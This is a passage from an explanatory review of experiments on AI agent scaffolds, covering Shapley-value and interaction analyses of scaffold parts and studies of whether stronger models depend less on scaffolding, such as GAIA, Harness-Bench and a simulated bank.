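The Shapley values add up to 0.163, the difference between the full scaffold (0.210) and no parts at all (0.047). They differ slightly from the main effects because a main effect weights all 16 combinations of the other parts equally, whereas a Shapley value gives more weight to the combinations with none or all of the other parts. With only two factors, the two measures would be equal.

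The standard error of about 0.07 given earlier for an interaction between four cells implies a standard error of about 0.035 for a single cell and about 0.016 for each Shapley value in the table. The value for tools is eleven standard errors from zero, those for planning and structured reasoning are a little under two, and those for memory and reflection are one or less. So tools clearly help, planning probably hurts, and the order of the remaining parts is uncertain.

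Liu summarises the table by saying that tool use captures 70% of the scaffold's value. That figure matches the value for tools divided by the sum of all five absolute values. Tools account for 109% of the actual gain, because planning and memory reduce it.

Interaction dividends show where the credit comes from. *Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) gives the general definition: the dividend of a group is what the group achieves minus the dividends of all the smaller groups inside it. For tools, structured reasoning and reflection, the 8B scores give these dividends:

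| Group | Dividend (F1) |
|---|---|
| Tools | +0.237 |
| Structured reasoning | +0.052 |
| Reflection | +0.003 |
| Tools and structured reasoning | −0.119 |
| Tools and reflection | −0.075 |
| Structured reasoning and reflection | −0.048 |
| All three | +0.174 |

The dividends sum to 0.224, the gain of the three-part scaffold over no parts. The Shapley value divides each dividend equally among the parts in its group. It belongs to a family of rules that *Beyond Shapley Values* calls the Harsanyi set, and the other rules in the family use unequal weights. Calculating the dividends doesn't require a choice of weights, but they do depend on the starting scaffold and the scale.

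The scaffold with all three parts scores 0.271, below tools alone at 0.284. Liu calls the triple's dividend the largest interaction in the data and describes it as synergy, but the positive dividend means that the harm from adding the other two parts to tools doesn't accumulate. Each lowers the tools score by about 0.07 on its own, so together they would lower it to 0.145 if their effects added up.

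The dividend is also uncertain. Liu's 95% interval runs from just above zero to 0.35, and Liu labels the result exploratory. Dividends are noisier for larger groups, because the dividend of k parts combines 2ᵏ cells. If each cell has a standard error of 0.035, the standard error of the dividend is 0.07 for a pair, 0.10 for a triple and 0.20 for all five parts, which is more than the full scaffold's gain.

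Such credit also varies between tasks. *Understanding and Optimizing Agentic Workflows via Shapley value* (2025) divides improvements over a Llama 3 8B baseline among modules for planning, reasoning, action and reflection. On tasks that involve operating a computer through a terminal, reasoning received more credit than planning, and reflection received almost none. The researchers attribute the result for reflection to the weak feedback that these tasks give an agent to reflect on.

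### Choosing parts one at a time

Developers rarely test all 32 combinations of five scaffold parts. A common shortcut is to start with one useful part, keep adding whichever other part helps most, and stop when nothing helps. On HotpotQA with the 8B model, this procedure starts with tools and stops there, because adding any of the other four parts lowers the score. Using tools alone happens to be the best scaffold in the table. On GSM8K, the procedure also starts with tools, at 22%, and stops there for the same reason. It never reaches the combination of tools, structured reasoning and reflection, which solves 43%.

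The GSM8K result depends on an interaction between structured reasoning and reflection. Each lowers the score when added to tools alone, but together they raise it by 21 points, so their interaction with tools present is at least 21 points. Liu reports that the three-way dividend on GSM8K is only about one point, so the two parts reinforce each other almost as much without tools. Adding parts one at a time and keeping only those that raise the score would miss this pair, because either part lowers the score when added first.

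Removing one part at a time from the full scaffold has the same weakness. In the table above, structured reasoning lowers the score by 0.067 when added to tools alone, but raises it by 0.068 when added to the other four parts. Two careful developers could therefore publish opposite findings about the same instructions. If they continued, the one adding parts would end with tools alone, while the one removing parts would drop memory, then planning, and end with tools, structured reasoning and reflection. The final scores, 0.284 and 0.271, are too close to tell apart with one seed.

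Adding parts one at a time is much safer if returns diminish, meaning that a part never adds more to a larger scaffold than to a smaller one contained in it. Liu checked all 325 comparisons that five parts allow and found that the part added more to the larger scaffold in 183 of them, or 56%.

### Why an additive model fits well anyway

Despite these failures, Liu's simplest statistical model fits well. It predicts the 8B model's score on HotpotQA as a constant plus a fixed amount for each part present, with no interactions between parts, and accounts for 91.6% of the variance across the 32 scaffolds. Liu found it better than a model that also had a term for each of the ten pairs of parts. Yet the largest departures from diminishing returns are mostly parts that change from harmful to helpful as the scaffold grows. For example, structured reasoning lowers the score by 0.068 when added to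 tools but raises it by 0.094 when planning and reflection are also there.

Both findings can hold because the 91.6% mostly reflects the effect of tools. Knowing only whether a scaffold contains tools accounts for 86% of the variance in Liu's scores, and the fixed amounts for the other four parts account for another five or six points. The effects that change sign are all small, so they hardly affect a percentage calculated over scaffolds that score 0.04 and scaffolds that score 0.20. But a developer would choose among the 16 scaffolds that have tools, and within that group the additive model accounts for only about 37% of the variance.

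The other 63% within the tools group could come from interactions or from noise, and noise alone could produce nearly all of it. After the additive fit, the scores of the 16 scaffolds with tools still scatter by about 0.038, and a single cell varies by about 0.035 from run to run.

This also explains why the pairwise model did worse. It has 16 parameters, ten of them for the pairs, and only 32 scores to fit. Adding the pairs slightly raised the share of variance explained in those scores, from 91.6% to 93.7%. But when Liu predicted each score from the other 31, the share of variance predicted fell from 87.2% to 74.8%, so much of what the extra terms had fitted was noise. The interactions may not be zero, but 32 single runs are too few to estimate them.

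The 183 failures in 325 comparisons (56%) are weaker evidence of interaction than they look. If the effects of the parts added up, each part would add the same amount to the smaller and the larger scaffold, and noise alone would make about half the comparisons fail. None of the 20 largest departures was statistically significant after Liu corrected for the number of tests.

### The same parts with other models

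The gap between the best scaffold and the full one shrinks across the three models that Liu compares:

| HotpotQA, F1 | Tools alone | All five parts | Best scaffold | Best over all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, average of ten seeds | 0.233 | 0.177 | 0.233 (tools alone) | 32% |
| Llama 70B, one seed | 0.369 | 0.372 | 0.441 (tools and reflection) | 19% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, one seed | 0.396 | 0.398 | 0.398 | about 0% |

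Liu suggests that redundant parts hurt performance less as models become more capable. Later sections cover controlled tests of that idea. The evidence here is thin, partly because the percentages compare different things. The best scaffold for the 8B model is tools alone, but for the 70B model it is the highest of 32 single runs, which luck inflates. If tools alone is compared with all five parts for both models, the gap is 32% for the 8B model and already zero for the 70B model. The 70B model's 19% gap from its best scaffold is also not statistically significant (p = 0.13).

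Haiku's result is also hard to interpret. With Haiku, all the scaffolds of one to five parts that Liu tested scored between 0.395 and 0.398, below the 70B model's best score. If Haiku is the more capable model, something else may be lowering its scores, such as the four-step limit or F1's penalty for extra words in an answer.

With the 8B Llama model, no scaffold that adds parts to tools beats tools alone, but with the 70B Llama model, 14 of 15 do. However, these 14 comparisons all use the same single run of the 70B model with tools alone. That run scored 0.369 and the 15 larger scaffolds averaged 0.405, a difference of about one standard error if the 70B model's scores vary as much between seeds as the 8B model's. Running the 70B model with tools alone on more seeds would take little compute and could strengthen or overturn the finding.

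The tasks limit what one can conclude from any of these models. Liu used question answering and arithmetic tasks and allowed at most four reasoning steps. A plan or a record of known facts is of little use in four steps. The tools block also contains the command for submitting an answer, so half of the 32 scaffolds score near zero partly because they lack that command. The 86% of variance attributed to tools therefore partly reflects that design decision.

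Experiments on longer tasks find larger effects. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents up to 300 steps and a written plan that the model updates with a special tool and sees again at every step. With the 30-billion-parameter model of Nvidia's Nemotron-3 family, planning raised the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved from 13.6% to 25.2%. It also reduced the share of runs that ended before the model had edited any file from 69% to 28%. With the 550-billion-parameter model, planning lowered the score by two points, which was not statistically significant. Liu's negative value for planning doesn't carry over to this kind of planning.

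However, Fan and colleagues removed either the plan or the specialised file and search tools from a full scaffold, but never both together, so their experiment was not a factorial over planning and tools. For the smallest model, removing the plan lowered the score by 11.6 points and removing the tools lowered it by 15.0. If these losses were additive, removing both would lower the score by 26.6 points, but the full scaffold scored only 25.2. Barring noise in the scores, the effects of the two parts must therefore overlap, and testing the scaffold without either part would show by how much.

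### A factorial in which one part dominates

Adding parts one at a time sometimes works. *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (Zhang, Gallardo and colleagues, 2026) tested all eight combinations of three tools with OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The agent translated 400 theorems from textbook English into Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematics. One tool returns the Lean compiler's error messages, another looks up names and definitions in Lean's mathematical library, and the third gets a draft from a smaller specialist model. A translation counted as correct if it compiled and two language models judged that it meant the same as the original. A human expert agreed with 98% of the positive verdicts they checked, but had seen the models' scores.

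| Correct translations (%) | No other tool | Drafts | Lookup | Drafts and lookup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without compiler feedback | 19.75 | 24.50 | 33.00 | 36.00 |
| With compiler feedback | 61.25 | 58.75 | 62.00 | 60.50 |

Compiler feedback has a main effect of 32.3 points, lookup 6.8 and drafts 0.9. Lookup adds 12.4 points without feedback and 1.2 with it, an interaction of −11.1. The researchers explain that the compiler's error messages already contain much of what a lookup returns. Drafts add 3.9 points without feedback and subtract 2.0 with it, an interaction of −5.9. The researchers' 95% interval for the main effect of drafts is about three points either way. In this design an interaction is twice as uncertain as a main effect, so its interval is about six points either way. Feedback's overlap with lookup is therefore well established, but its overlap with drafts is borderline.

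A developer who added these tools one at a time would pick feedback first, then lookup, and stop at 62.0%, the highest of the eight scores. This works here because the strongest tool is best on its own and the others mostly duplicate it. But on GSM8K, the two parts that mattered helped only when used together.

This experiment can't show whether the interactions depend on the model. The researchers also ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only with no tools and with all three. Both rose from about 28% to 65.5%, while GPT-5.2 rose from 19.75% to 60.5%, and the researchers take this to confirm that compiler feedback dominates in more than one model. The scores fit that claim, but they reflect only the combined gain from all three tools. Testing it would require removing compiler feedback from the other two models and measuring how far their scores fall.

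### Running half of the combinations

Each optional part doubles the number of combinations, so some researchers run only a chosen fraction of them. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) describes an experiment that tested eight of the 16 combinations of four optional parts. In this design, pairwise interactions do not distort the estimates of the main effects, but they cannot be separated from each other. The combination that the main effects predicted to be best was not among the eight, so the researchers ran it too.

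Baltes and Treude plan a similar experiment with five optional features of the pi scaffold: a permission check, subagents, a planning mode, a to-do list and a method for shortening the conversation. They will run 16 of the 32 combinations, with one open and one commercial model. Their design can separate every main effect and every pairwise interaction if interactions among three or more features are negligible. They support this assumption with a study of configurable software, in which the most common interactions were between pairs of features.

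Liu's table provides a test of this design, because its 32 cells split into two such halves, the scaffolds with an odd number of parts and those with an even number. The main effect of tools is 0.158 in the odd half and 0.165 in the even half, against 0.162 in the full table, so half the runs would have been enough to estimate it. The average interaction between structured reasoning and reflection is 0.058 in one half and 0.004 in the other, against 0.031 in the full table, so either half alone would have been misleading. Part of the difference may be noise, and part may be the three-way interaction among tools, memory and planning, which neither half can separate from the interaction between structured reasoning and reflection. Baltes and Treude also plan repeated attempts at each task, which reduces noise but can't separate interactions that the design mixes together.

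### Splitting a training gain among roles

The same method applies to changes in the model. Chandradevan and colleagues used it to study the gain from reinforcement learning in search agents. The factors were the four roles described earlier (reasoning, deciding whether to search, writing the query and answering), and either the untrained or the trained model filled each role. The scaffold stayed the same throughout and allowed up to four searches per question.

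The two models write a single transcript together. If the trained model has the reasoning role and the untrained model has the decision, for example, the trained model writes its reasoning and then chooses whether to search or answer. The software discards that choice and has the untrained model make its own, based on the same text. A live search engine answers each query with Wikipedia passages, so a different query changes the evidence in all later steps. Chandradevan and colleagues ran all 16 assignments of roles on 1,000 questions each from HotpotQA and Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that mostly need a single search.

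They also checked whether the software itself changed the result. When one model filled all four roles, its score was within about a point of its score in the original software in 28 of 32 comparisons, and within 2.3 points in the other four.

The results on Natural Questions for two models of similar size show how differently a Shapley value can arise. Both columns give the credit of the reasoning role, in percentage points of exactly correct answers:

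| Credit for reasoning | Qwen2.5 3B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Dividend of reasoning alone | +18.8 | +0.1 |
| Half of its dividends with one other role | −0.7 | +5.7 |
| A third of its dividends with two other roles | +2.9 | +3.8 |
| A quarter of the dividend of all four roles | −0.4 | +0.7 |
| Shapley value | 20.6 | 10.3 |
| Total gain from training | 29.4 | 31.6 |

With Qwen, giving the untrained agent only the trained model's reasoning would add 18.8 of the 29.4 points. With Llama, the same swap would add 0.1 points, although reasoning has a Shapley value of 10.3. Most of that value comes from a joint effect with the decision role. Trained decisions alone lower the score by 2.5 points, but trained reasoning and decisions together raise it by 6.4.

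The smaller groups give more reliable results here, as they do in Liu's table. Chandradevan and colleagues put the noise in one score at about one point. A dividend for two roles combines four scores, so its standard error is about two points. Llama's dividend of 8.8 for reasoning and decisions is well above that. The dividend for all four roles combines 16 scores, so its standard error is about four points. All eight values they report for it lie between −4.1 and +3.3, so they could all be noise.

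A further difficulty is that in 14 of the 16 assignments, each model has to continue from text that the other wrote, which neither would do in normal use. A low score for such a mixture may mean that the trained role adds little on its own, or that the untrained model performs badly on an unfamiliar style of text. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations. The dividends accurately describe how the mixtures score, but treating them as skills that the model acquired in training is a further inference.

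Credit also depends on how strictly the researchers score answers. On Natural Questions, the answer role receives 38% of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's gain under exact matching but −5% under more lenient scoring, because training had mostly taught this model to present its answers in the required form. With the instruction-tuned 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the answer role keeps most of its credit under lenient scoring, so the content of the answers had improved.

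Two versions of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, trained with the reinforcement learning algorithms GRPO and PPO, made similar gains on Natural Questions, 22.7 and 20.8 points respectively. Reasoning accounts for 40% of the GRPO version's gain and deciding when to search accounts for 9%. For the PPO version, the shares are −27% and 77%. Chandradevan and colleagues attribute the difference to search behaviour, since the GRPO version searches about once per question and the PPO version uses all four searches that the scaffold allows. If they are right, changing the scaffold's search limit would change how much of the same model's training gain is attributed to reasoning.

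## Controlled tests of whether stronger models need less scaffolding

Many developers expect scaffolds to matter less as models improve, because they see a scaffold as making up for what a model does badly. A model that already plans and checks its own work would then gain little from software that makes it do so. Two results from the previous section fit this expectation. In Liu's tests, the gap between the best scaffold and the full one was smaller for Claude Haiku 4.5 than for Llama 8B. Fan and colleagues found that planning nearly doubled the score of a 30-billion-parameter model but gave no measurable gain to a 550-billion-parameter one. If this pattern were general, the interaction between a better model and a better scaffold would always be negative, and an upgrade would get more credit when made first than when made second.

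The claim that stronger models need less scaffolding can mean that adding scaffold parts helps weak models more than strong ones. It can also mean that a strong model's score varies less from scaffold to scaffold, whichever scaffold is best. The second can be true without the first when an elaborate scaffold harms a weak model. The weak model's score then depends heavily on the choice of scaffold, even though the model needs less scaffolding.

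### Three scaffolds and five models on GAIA

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested the claim in a preregistered experiment, publishing the hypotheses and analysis plan before the runs began. Starace predicted that the gap between the best and worst scaffolds would be smaller for frontier models than for mid-tier models. Five models attempted 53 Level 1 and 86 Level 2 questions from GAIA, three times each in three scaffolds, for a planned total of 6,255 attempts. Three of the models were Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, which are its small, medium and large tiers. The others were Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

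The simplest scaffold is a loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting until it answers. The planner-actor-rater scaffold uses the same model in three roles. The planner writes a short list of next steps, the actor carries them out with tools and submits an answer, and the rater accepts the answer or sends it back with a reason, after which the planner revises the list. In the planner-then-executor scaffold, the model writes one detailed plan without tools, and the same model then carries it out from a fresh prompt, with no step for revising the plan or checking the answer.

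During the runs, Anthropic's service began to return an error code that its published software library could not read. The fault ended 314 attempts, all by Claude models in the two structured scaffolds. These are the percentages of correct answers without those attempts:

| Correct answers (%) | Level 1: loop | Level 1: planner-actor-rater | Level 1: planner-then-executor | Level 2: loop | Level 2: planner-actor-rater | Level 2: planner-then-executor |
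|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 45.9 | 48.3 | 23.4 | 31.4 | 50.7 | 24.5 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 66.0 | 78.9 | 79.5 | 52.3 | 74.4 | 71.0 |
| Opus 4.7 | 83.0 | 80.7 | 83.6 | 55.8 | 83.7 | 82.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.6 | 83.0 | 84.3 | 69.4 | 75.2 | 86.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.1 | 84.3 | 84.9 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 82.2 |

At Level 1, the gap between the best and worst scaffold shrinks as models get stronger, as predicted, from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On the harder Level 2 questions, the gaps are 26, 22 and 28 points, so they no longer shrink. The Level 2 intervals overlap heavily (17 to 36 points for Haiku, 21 to 36 for Opus), so the three models could be equally sensitive to the choice of scaffold.

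The gap is the highest of three scaffold scores minus the lowest, so noise alone makes it positive, and a 95% interval for it will nearly always exclude zero. Starace notes that the interval for GPT-5.5's 5.8-point gap at Level 2 narrowly excludes zero, but none of the three differences between pairs of scaffolds is distinguishable from zero for that model.

The gap also doesn't show whether a model is sensitive because elaborate scaffolds help it or because they harm it. At Level 2, Opus does worst with the loop, and it scores more than 26 points higher with either structured scaffold. Haiku does worst with planner-then-executor, which halves its Level 1 score compared with the loop. Perhaps a weak model's poor plan spoils the whole attempt when nothing revises it, but the experiment did not test this.

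### The test for an interaction

Starace tested whether scaffold effects differ between models with a mixed-effects logistic regression. It predicts the log-odds that an attempt succeeds:

log-odds of success = question + level + model + scaffold + (model × scaffold)

The question term allows some questions to be harder than others. It is a random effect, meaning that the regression treats the questions as a sample from a larger population. The regression is called "mixed" because it combines this random effect with fixed effects for the other factors. Without the last term, a scaffold would add the same log-odds to every model. The last term adds (3 − 1) × (5 − 1) = 8 coefficients that let a scaffold's effect vary across models.

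The likelihood-ratio test compares how probable the observed results are under the statistical model with and without the interaction. Including the interaction raises the logarithm of that probability from −2,970.0 to −2,928.5. The test statistic is twice that increase, 82.95. If there were no interaction, the statistic would average about 8 and exceed 15.5 only 5% of the time. The p-value is below 0.0001.

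This is probably too small, because the regression doesn't account for some questions happening to suit a particular configuration, and so treats three attempts at the same question as more independent than they are. Even if the second and third attempts added no information, though, the statistic would be about 28 and the interaction would still be significant (p < 0.001).

The test shows that scaffold effects differ across models but not how they differ, and the pattern depends on how the attempts lost to the fault are counted. Starace's primary analysis, which produced the statistic of 82.95, counts the 314 lost attempts as failures. In that analysis, planner-actor-rater raises Opus's log-odds by 0.40, and its effects on the other four models are all within one standard error of that figure. Nearly all of the interaction comes from planner-then-executor, which raises the log-odds by 0.08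 for Opus and 1.10 for Gemini but lowers them by 0.90 for Haiku. When the lost attempts are left out, planner-actor-rater adds 1.20 for Opus and significantly less for Haiku, Gemini and GPT-5.5.

Counting the lost attempts as failures understates how well the structured scaffolds perform, since some of those attempts would have succeeded. Leaving them out may overstate it, because the fault arose after the software had cut earlier web addresses from the conversation to save space. That happens in long attempts, which are more common on hard questions. Assuming that all the lost attempts failed gives a lower bound on the gain from a structured scaffold, and assuming that all succeeded gives an upper bound. At Level 2, the gain from planner-actor-rater over the loop is between 14 and 31 points for Opus, 10 and 26 for Sonnet, and 11 and 27 for Haiku. These ranges overlap, so the experiment can't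 establish which Claude model gains the most from planner-actor-rater.

### Different tools in the plain loop

The preregistration called for identical tools in all three scaffolds, but the loop ran with the tools of an existing implementation. It had a web browser where the structured scaffolds had web search, and it lacked their text editor. Comparisons with the loop therefore measure the tools and the structure together. Starace calls planner-actor-rater against planner-then-executor the clean comparison, and the two measures give different pictures:

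| Percentage points, lost attempts left out | Best minus worst scaffold, Level 1 | Best minus worst scaffold, Level 2 | Planner-then-executor minus planner-actor-rater, Level 1 | Planner-then-executor minus planner-actor-rater, Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 25.0 | 26.2 | −25.0 | −26.2 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 13.4 | 22.1 | +0.5 | −3.5 |
| Opus 4.7 | 2.9 | 27.9 | +2.9 | −1.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.7 | 16.7 | +1.3 | +10.9 |
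| GPT-5.5 | 3.8 | 5.8 | +0.6 | +4.3 |

With the tools held fixed, changing the scaffold moves Haiku's score by about 25 points at both levels, but moves Sonnet's and Opus's scores by less than four. Among the Claude models, then, the scaffold effect shrinks for stronger models as predicted, on both easy and hard questions. The prediction fails at Level 2 only when the plain loop is included, because Sonnet and Opus score far lower there than in the two scaffolds that have a search tool. This is still a scaffold effect, since tools are part of a scaffold, but it may reflect web search more than planning or review.

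Gemini is an exception to the pattern. At Level 2, it scores 10.9 points higher with planner-then-executor than with planner-actor-rater (95% interval 3.5 to 18.6), while Haiku scores 26.2 points lower (16.8 to 35.8). This reversal between two scaffolds with the same tools is the experiment's most secure result, and it remains when the lost attempts count as failures.

Starace also concludes that model family, rather than ability, determines which models benefit from the planner-actor-rater scaffold. At Level 2, this scaffold beats the loop by 19 to 28 points for the three Claude models, but by only 6 points for Gemini and 2 for GPT-5.5, and the intervals for those two include zero. However, the test has only one model from Google and one from OpenAI, so their results could reflect those particular models rather than their families. The search tool also uses each developer's own search service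 where one exists, so the Claude models may have gained from Anthropic's search rather than from the three roles.

Starace had planned to run the models with their reasoning mode on but turned it off because the cost was unpredictable. A scaffold that makes the model plan may partly replace that reasoning, so these gains may overstate what the scaffolds would add in normal use. Fifteen of the 30 cells are incomplete, all from Claude models. The answers to these questions are also public, so models may have seen some of them in training.

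### Six scaffolds and eight models

Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Bench*, found that weaker models were more sensitive to the scaffold. They wrote 106 tasks that agents complete offline in isolated workspaces, including software maintenance, data analysis and office work. Eight models attempted every task once in each of six scaffolds, for 5,088 attempts. The score for a task is a product:

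score = security × completion × process

Completion measures the quality of the finished work from 0 to 1. Process, also from 0 to 1, averages three ratings that another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, gives the record of the agent's actions for error handling, tool use and consistency. Security is 0 if the agent broke an explicit rule on permissions or security, and 1 otherwise. The three scores are multiplied, so an agent that scores 0.9 on completion and 0.8 on process gets 0.72, or 0 if it broke a security rule by exposing a password.

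Averaged over the eight models, scores range from 52.4 out of 100 for the OpenClaw scaffold to 76.2 for NanoBot. For each model, Yao and colleagues computed the variance of its average scores in the six scaffolds. Models with higher average scores tended to have lower variances. The researchers suggest that stronger models tolerate differences in prompts, tool interfaces and error handling better.

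This evidence concerns sensitivity, not the amount of scaffolding. The six scaffolds are complete products with their default settings, and nobody has ranked them from less scaffolding to more. Yao and colleagues make this distinction in their discussion, where they expect stronger models to need less step-by-step guidance but still to need permission limits, stored state and objective checks, because better reasoning does not supply these.

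Scores capped at 100 leave strong models less room to vary, so the reported pattern would tend to appear even if the scaffolds affected all models equally in log-odds. Yao and colleagues present their results as descriptive, and a trend across eight models with one attempt per task would be hard to test.

### Rules of conduct in a simulated bank

*The Harness Is the Model* (Huyut, 2026) shows no clear relation between a model's ability and its sensitivity to the scaffold. Four open models acted as customer-service agents for an invented bank. Their instructions were a forty-section manual, partly paraphrased from EU law, with rules such as refunding unauthorised payments reported within thirteen months. A case counts as correct if the log of the agent's actions and messages contains everything the manual requires and nothing it forbids. Each model handled 156 cases in each of five scaffolds,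 for 3,120 conversations.

In the pipeline scaffold, software looks up all the relevant facts and the model returns one decision. In the tool loop, the model makes the lookups itself. The other three scaffolds each change the tool loop in one way. One removes the manual from the prompt, so the model has to search it. Another adds eighty harmless entries of customer history. The third has a second copy of the same model review every state-changing action and every message before it goes through.

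| Correct cases (%) | DeepSeek V4 Flash | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Qwen3.8 Flash Next | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | 88.5 | 88.5 | 91.7 | 93.6 |
| Tool loop | 84.6 | 88.5 | 89.7 | 92.3 |
| Manual by search | 89.7 | 87.8 | 82.1 | 89.7 |
| Long history | 85.9 | 87.8 | 88.5 | 91.7 |
| Reviewer | 92.9 | 89.7 | 93.6 | 92.3 |
| Best minus worst | 8.3 | 1.9 | 11.5 | 3.8 |

Qwen ranks first of the four models with the reviewer and last when it has to search the manual. DeepSeek V4 Flash ranks last in the tool loop and ties for first when it searches the manual. Each score has a 95% interval of roughly five points either way, so Huyut treats these rank changes as a warning against testing in a single scaffold, not as a reliable ordering.

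The test for an interaction between model and scaffold gives only suggestive evidence that the scaffold's effect differs between models (chi-squared = 19.8, 12 degrees of freedom, p = 0.07). In separate tests for each model, the scaffold clearly matters for Qwen (p < 0.001) and has no detectable effect on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (p = 0.92). These separate results do not establish that the effects differ, because neither test compares the models directly.

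The four models' average scores across the five scaffolds run from 88.3% to 91.9%, too narrow a range to properly test whether stronger models need less scaffolding. Within that range, neither a model's ability nor its developer predicts how much its score depends on the scaffold. The two DeepSeek models have almost the same average, but the gap between the best and worst scaffolds is 8.3 points for one and 1.9 for the other.

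### Native scaffolds against a bare shell

Ramp, a business software company, compared coding models in their native scaffolds, the ones their developers ship, with the same models in a generic scaffold that offers only a bash command line. The maintainers of SWE-bench likewise run a leaderboard with every model in a minimal bash environment, to make models easier to compare. The blogger micjm (2026), in *Smart models probably don't need their own harness*, picked out the models in Ramp's results that lost the most and the least performance in the generic scaffold. The index in this table measures general ability and comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks models.

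| Model | Index | Native scaffold (% solved) | Bash only (% solved) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 21 | 52.4 | 42.6 | −9.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 42 | 70.4 | 60.6 | −9.8 |
| Grok 4.7 | 35 | 64.4 | 55.4 | −9.0 |
| Muse Wonder | 41 | 58.6 | 57.8 | −0.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | 62 | 73.4 | 73.0 | −0.4 |
| Opus 5.5 | 52 | 67.8 | 71.2 | +3.4 |

micjm fitted a line to the change in score against the index across 13 models. Stronger models lost less in the generic scaffold (p = 0.051), and the index accounted for 30% of the variance in the changes. This is modest support for the claim that stronger models need less scaffolding.

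The table suggests that a model's developer may also matter. GPT-6.1 Terra and Muse Wonder have nearly the same index, but Terra loses 9.8 points and Muse Wonder 0.8. Both OpenAI models lose 9.8 points although their indexes are 21 points apart. The two Anthropic models, Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, hardly lose anything, but they also have the highest indexes of the six, so developer, ability or both could explain their results. Opus 5.5's gain may be noise. All the solve rates in the table are multiples of 0.2, which is consistent with 500 attempts per configuration, and with that many attempts the difference between two scores has a standard error of about three points.

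A small result from the data company Snowflake points the same way. *Benchmarking Coding Agents at Scale* reports that Opus 5 had matching pass rates in four scaffolds on 65 tasks based on changes to the company's own code, but the smaller Haiku 5.5 passed more trials in one mode of Snowflake's own agent than in Claude Code. Snowflake was testing its own product, and the tasks left Opus 5 little room to improve, since it solved 62 of the 65 at least once in three trials in that mode of Snowflake's agent.

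### Scaffold parts that developers removed

If stronger models need less scaffolding, developers should be able to delete parts of a scaffold when they upgrade the model. One cited example is d0, an agent from the web company Vercel that turns questions into database queries. According to the retelling in *Why AI Agent Reliability Depends More on the Harness Than the Model*, d0 started with 15 specialised tools, including ones for searching the catalogue, planning the analysis and checking query syntax, and it worked better with fewer.

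This second-hand account doesn't connect the change to a model upgrade. The tools may have been unhelpful from the start, as most of Liu's extra parts were with the 8B model. To show that a better model made them unnecessary, Vercel would have to test the old and new scaffolds with both the old and the new model, and find that the tools helped the old model but not the new one.

### Where the models start on the scale

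Sorted by direction, the results disagree, but the disagreement has some order. This table sets a weaker model beside a stronger one for several changes of scaffold, leaving out the attempts that Starace lost to the fault:

| Change of scaffold | Weaker model | Stronger model | Larger gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bash only to native scaffold (Ramp's data) | GPT-6 Luna: 42.6 to 52.4 | Opus 5.5: 71.2 to 67.8 | weaker |
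| Loop to planner-actor-rater, GAIA Level 1 | Sonnet 4.6: 66.0 to 78.9 | Opus 4.7: 83.0 to 80.7 | weaker |
| Loop to planner-actor-rater, GAIA Level 2 | Haiku 4.5: 31.4 to 50.7 | Opus 4.7: 55.8 to 83.7 | stronger |
| Adding reflection to tools (Liu, F1 × 100) | Llama 8B: 28.4 to 21.2 | Llama 70B: 36.9 to 44.1 | stronger |

Where the weaker model gains more, the stronger one starts above 70. Where the stronger model gains more, it starts below 60 and has room to improve. An invented example shows how this can happen without any difference in how the models use the scaffold. Suppose that a scaffold adds exactly 1 to the log-odds of success for every model on every task:

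| Invented success rates (%) | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks | 50 to 73 (+23) | 92 to 97 (+5) |
| Hard tasks | 5 to 12 (+7) | 38 to 62 (+24) |

An experimenter who used only the easy tasks would conclude that weak models gain the most from scaffolding, because the strong model already scores near the ceiling on them. Using only the hard tasks would suggest that strong models gain the most, because the weak model scores near the floor.

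In Huyut's first pilot, the agents handled between 97.3% and 100% of cases correctly in every scaffold, so Huyut made the tasks harder before the main experiment. Even then, scores on seven of the eleven groups of rules stayed near the ceiling in every scaffold except the one with search. Starace predicted that planner-then-executor would help most on questions that come with documents to read. The Level 2 results are not a fair test of this prediction, because Gemini and GPT-5.5 already answered all of these questions correctly in the plain loop, while Haiku answered only 30% of them even with a plan.

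A ceiling at 100% does not fully explain the GAIA results. On the log-odds scale, planner-actor-rater raises Opus's score by 1.40 at Level 2 and lowers it by 0.16 at Level 1, and these changes would be about equal if that ceiling were the only cause. The ceiling at Level 1 may be lower than 100%. The best scores of Opus, Gemini and GPT-5.5 there are 83.6%, 84.3% and 84.9%, so perhaps about 15% of the questions are out of reach for any agent with these tools. Another possibility is that review and replanning help more on longer tasks, which give an agent more chances to go wrong. At Level 2, agents that hit a tool error still reached the right answer 57% of the time with planner-actor-rater and 38% in the loop. Starace considers both kinds of explanation and says the data are insufficient to choose between them.

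Some failures persist in every scaffold because the model lacks an ability the task requires. In the simulated bank, customers could withdraw from a loan within 14 days of signing, and the agents had to count the days themselves. They handled 67% to 71% of these cases correctly in every scaffold. The reviewer made no difference, presumably because it was the same model and made the same mistake. Huyut recommends counting the days with a few lines of ordinary code, which would probably help models that count badly but not those that count well. Scaffold parts of this kind should help weaker models more, whereas parts that call the model again can only use abilities it already has.

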